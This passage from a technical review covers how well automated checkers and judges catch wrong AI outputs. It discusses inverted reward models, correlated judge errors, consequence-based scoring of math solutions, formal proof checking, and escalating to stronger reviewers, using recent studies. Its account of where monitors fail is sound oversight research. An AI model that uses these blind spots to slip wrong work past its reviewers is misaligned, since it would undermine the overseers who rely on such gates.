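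Even this depends on an assumption about how tiring each check is. Zhang and colleagues assigned the full multiplication a mental load of 0.20 and each small check at most 0.014. If the full multiplication had a load of 0.10, its limit on F would be 0.034 and its guaranteed T would be 0.966, so the small checks would have almost no advantage. The researchers have not tested either review with people.

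The method also needs checks that have a known chance of exposing an error, regardless of the model's reply. Suppose a conference schedule must meet 100 requirements and violates one. A random check finds the violation only 1% of the time. If the reviewer performs 90% of checks correctly, getting F below 5% takes more than 300 passed checks.

In a 2020 experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, people judged arguments written in ordinary language, with each judge seeing only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable.

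*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) analyzes problems that split repeatedly into smaller parts. One run of its protocol catches a wrong final answer with probability ρ^−d, where d is the number of layers and ρ measures how easily mistakes in the parts can change the whole. With ρ = 3 and four layers, the chance is 1 in 81, and catching the error 95% of the time takes about 240 runs. The protocol is therefore practical only for shallow arguments or ones in which few mistakes can change the conclusion.

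### Checking consequences instead of appearance

A gate can also judge a solution by how useful it is for solving related problems, rather than by how it reads. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this for research-level mathematics in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*. They put a candidate solution into a language model's prompt as a worked example and had the model attempt related problems with known answers. The candidate's score was the share of attempts that succeeded, on the assumption that a correct method helps with related problems more than a wrong one.

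Mathematicians wrote the problems, and the researchers collected nine model-written solutions to each, four correct and five wrong. The AI judges also made 64 attempts per solution, so both methods had similar computing budgets.

| Evaluator | AUROC | Top-ranked solution correct |
|---|---|---|
| AceMath-72B reward model | 0.21 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B reward model | 0.34 | 37% |
| Qwen3-235B as judge | 0.69 | 63% |
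| Qwen3-235B, related problems | 0.71 | 73% |
| GPT-OSS-120B as judge | 0.71 | 67% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, related problems | 0.80 | 76% |

The two reward models ranked wrong solutions above correct ones, and AceMath's AUROC is among the clearest published signs of inversion. Son and colleagues attribute the weak results to a smaller computing budget, since a reward model scores each solution only once. But a small budget should push AUROC toward 0.5, not far below it. The researchers extended both models' inputs beyond the normal length limit, which may have distorted the scores. They also chose which solutions to include, so the figures don't show how often these reward models would favor errors in ordinary use.

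Testing a solution's consequences on related problems greatly reduced the share of wrong solutions accepted. With Qwen3-235B as the judge, a gate that accepts every solution scoring above the average for its problem accepted 53% of wrong solutions and 90% of correct ones written by models. When scores came from related problems instead, the gate accepted between 8% and 14% of wrong solutions across the four models tested, but only 52% of those correct solutions. J, the acceptance rate for correct solutions minus the rate for wrong ones, went from 0.37 to roughly 0.4, so the gate mostly became stricter.

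The gain was much clearer for solutions by mathematicians, which were often terse. When the smaller Qwen3-30B acted as a judge, it accepted 46% of these correct solutions but 53% of the wrong ones written by models. Chance could explain this conditional inversion, since there were only 70 expert solutions. When the gate used related problems instead, the same model accepted 57% of the expert solutions and at most 14% of the wrong ones.

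The method loses its advantage on easier problems, because the model solves the related problems regardless of which example it sees. On a set of contest problems, GPT-OSS-20B's top-ranked solution was correct 94% of the time when the model acted as a judge and 86% with related problems. The method also requires suitable related problems. The mathematicians received about $600 for each problem with its variants and solutions, though variants written by a language model also worked on difficult questions.

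#### Running code and checking proofs

Running a program is the most familiar test of consequences. Adding tests to a suite can never raise F or T, because any program that passes the longer suite also passes the shorter one. Extra tests therefore improve J only if they fail a larger share of wrong programs than of right ones, which isn't guaranteed. In the MBPP audit described earlier, only about half of the programs that passed the original suite but failed the extended one were wrong.

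A formal proof checker verifies every step of a proof that covers all the inputs in the statement. Its false-accept rate for the formal statement is close to zero. Its true-accept rate depends on whether someone can write the proof, since the checker rejects a true statement submitted without one.

The remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't match the claim the user had in mind, which Zhang and colleagues note that checking a proof cannot rule out. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. For one library for RISC-V chips, the proof establishes that single-threaded test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A user who read this as proof that the library is secure would be accepting a much broader claim. Someone still has to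 read the formal statement and decide whether it covers what matters, and polish can influence that decision too.

### Adding judges and overruling a majority

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes, as the theory of majority votes predicts. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested whether very different kinds of judge make different mistakes. The judges were three ordinary language models and two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return probabilities without writing out any reasoning. They assessed about 5,000 output-criterion pairs, all with human labels.

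The language models repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their mistakes had been independent. For the Decider, the figures were 87% and 48%. The judges' median verdict was never significantly better than the verdict of the most accurate single judge.

Some of these shared errors may not be errors. Human raters had disagreed on 62 of the 72 confident Jev errors that had several ratings, and the judges may not have known the raters' grading conventions. The study also measures agreement with human labels, so it shows that extra judges added little but not whether they raised F.

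#### How strong a checker must be

A useful gate can still do harm if it overrules better evidence. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues studied a system that draws four answers to a math problem from a small model (*Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, 2026). If the answers differ, a checker examines each distinct answer without seeing how many votes it received, and the system may then replace the majority answer.

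The checker's approval multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by T/F. To justify choosing a minority answer over the majority's, that ratio must satisfy

T/F > (odds that the majority answer is correct) / (odds that the minority answer is correct).

On practice problems from GSM8K, answers with one vote out of four were correct 9.7% of the time, answers with two votes 51.1%, and answers with three votes 77.8%. Overruling a three-to-one majority therefore requires T/F above about 32. If the votes split two, one and one, choosing a single-vote answer over the two-vote answer requires a ratio above about 10. T exceeding F is enough only when the votes are tied.

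When the small models checked their own answers, T/F was just 1.6 on GSM8K and 1.3 on MATH-500. These gates were not inverted, but using them to overrule votes lowered accuracy. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, did much better with the same instructions:

| Problems | Larger checker's T | Larger checker's F | Majority vote | With self-checking | With the larger checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.7% | 1.8% | 88.5% | 85.1% | 93.5% |
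| MATH-500 | 60.8% | 5.2% | 56.4% | 54.1% | 62.3% |
| JEEBench | 25.0% | 0.5% | 24.0% | 21.8% | 27.5% |

The last three columns give the accuracy of the final answers. JEEBench contains questions from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam.

Self-checking often failed even when the model looked at the right evidence. One problem set a price of $4 for each lawn mowing after the first four. The model quoted that condition word for word, then approved a solution that charged for every mowing.

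The larger checker kept F low on hard problems by rejecting most correct answers, which limited its usefulness. Its instructions seem to have contributed to these rejections, because they required a quotation for every fact and a verdict on every condition. When Agrawal and colleagues let the same checker reason freely and pick an answer, accuracy rose to 94.1% on GSM8K, 66.0% on MATH-500 and 36.7% on JEEBench.

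Half of the problems were altered versions that gpt-oss-120b had helped to approve, but it also beat majority voting on the unaltered originals. More importantly, the researchers did not measure how well gpt-oss-120b solves those originals directly. If it would have done better that way than every selection method, there would be little reason to have it check a weaker model's answers.

### Abstaining and escalating

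A gate can send some outputs to a stronger reviewer instead of judging them itself. The gate in the earlier example of mixed difficulty did no better than chance on unfamiliar questions. If it sent all of those to a stronger reviewer, 15 of the 20 answers it still accepted would be correct, compared with 21 of the 80 it accepted before. However, half of the questions would need another review.

Unfamiliar questions are hard to recognize. One simple signal is whether sampled answers agree, and the system that Agrawal and colleagues built skips the checker when all four answers match. This avoided a checker call on 74% of GSM8K problems. On JEEBench, only 10% of problems produced unanimous answers, and 46% of those answers were wrong. Agreement on a shared error looks the same as agreement on a correct answer, so the signal was least reliable where the model was weakest.

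The gate's confidence has a similar weakness. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated systems in which a decision model, Jev, judged every case and passed its least confident verdicts to a language model. Jev's confidence somewhat predicted whether its verdict was right on six of the seven sets with graded criteria (AUROC 0.57 to 0.70). But its confident errors went uncorrected, and the language models often repeated its mistakes on the cases they received.

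Even with thresholds tuned on the test data, escalating to a language model of the cheaper class beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points. Escalating to a more expensive class gained at most 1.7 points over the best judge of either class. The main benefit was lower cost, since on most sets escalation could match the best language model for less than half the price. To reduce false accepts, the second reviewer has to be right on cases the first one gets wrong. Developers can test this by giving it a sample of the first gate's known errors.

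Explicitly allowing the checker to reject every candidate worked better. When the four JEEBench answers differed, the free-reasoning checker declined to choose in 68% of cases, and the four answers included a correct one in only 6% of those. When it chose, it was right 98% of the time. Agrawal and colleagues had the system fall back on the majority answer whenever the checker declined, although that answer was nearly always wrong. A system that withheld the answer or sent the problem to a stronger solver would have avoided most of those errors while giving up very few correct answers.
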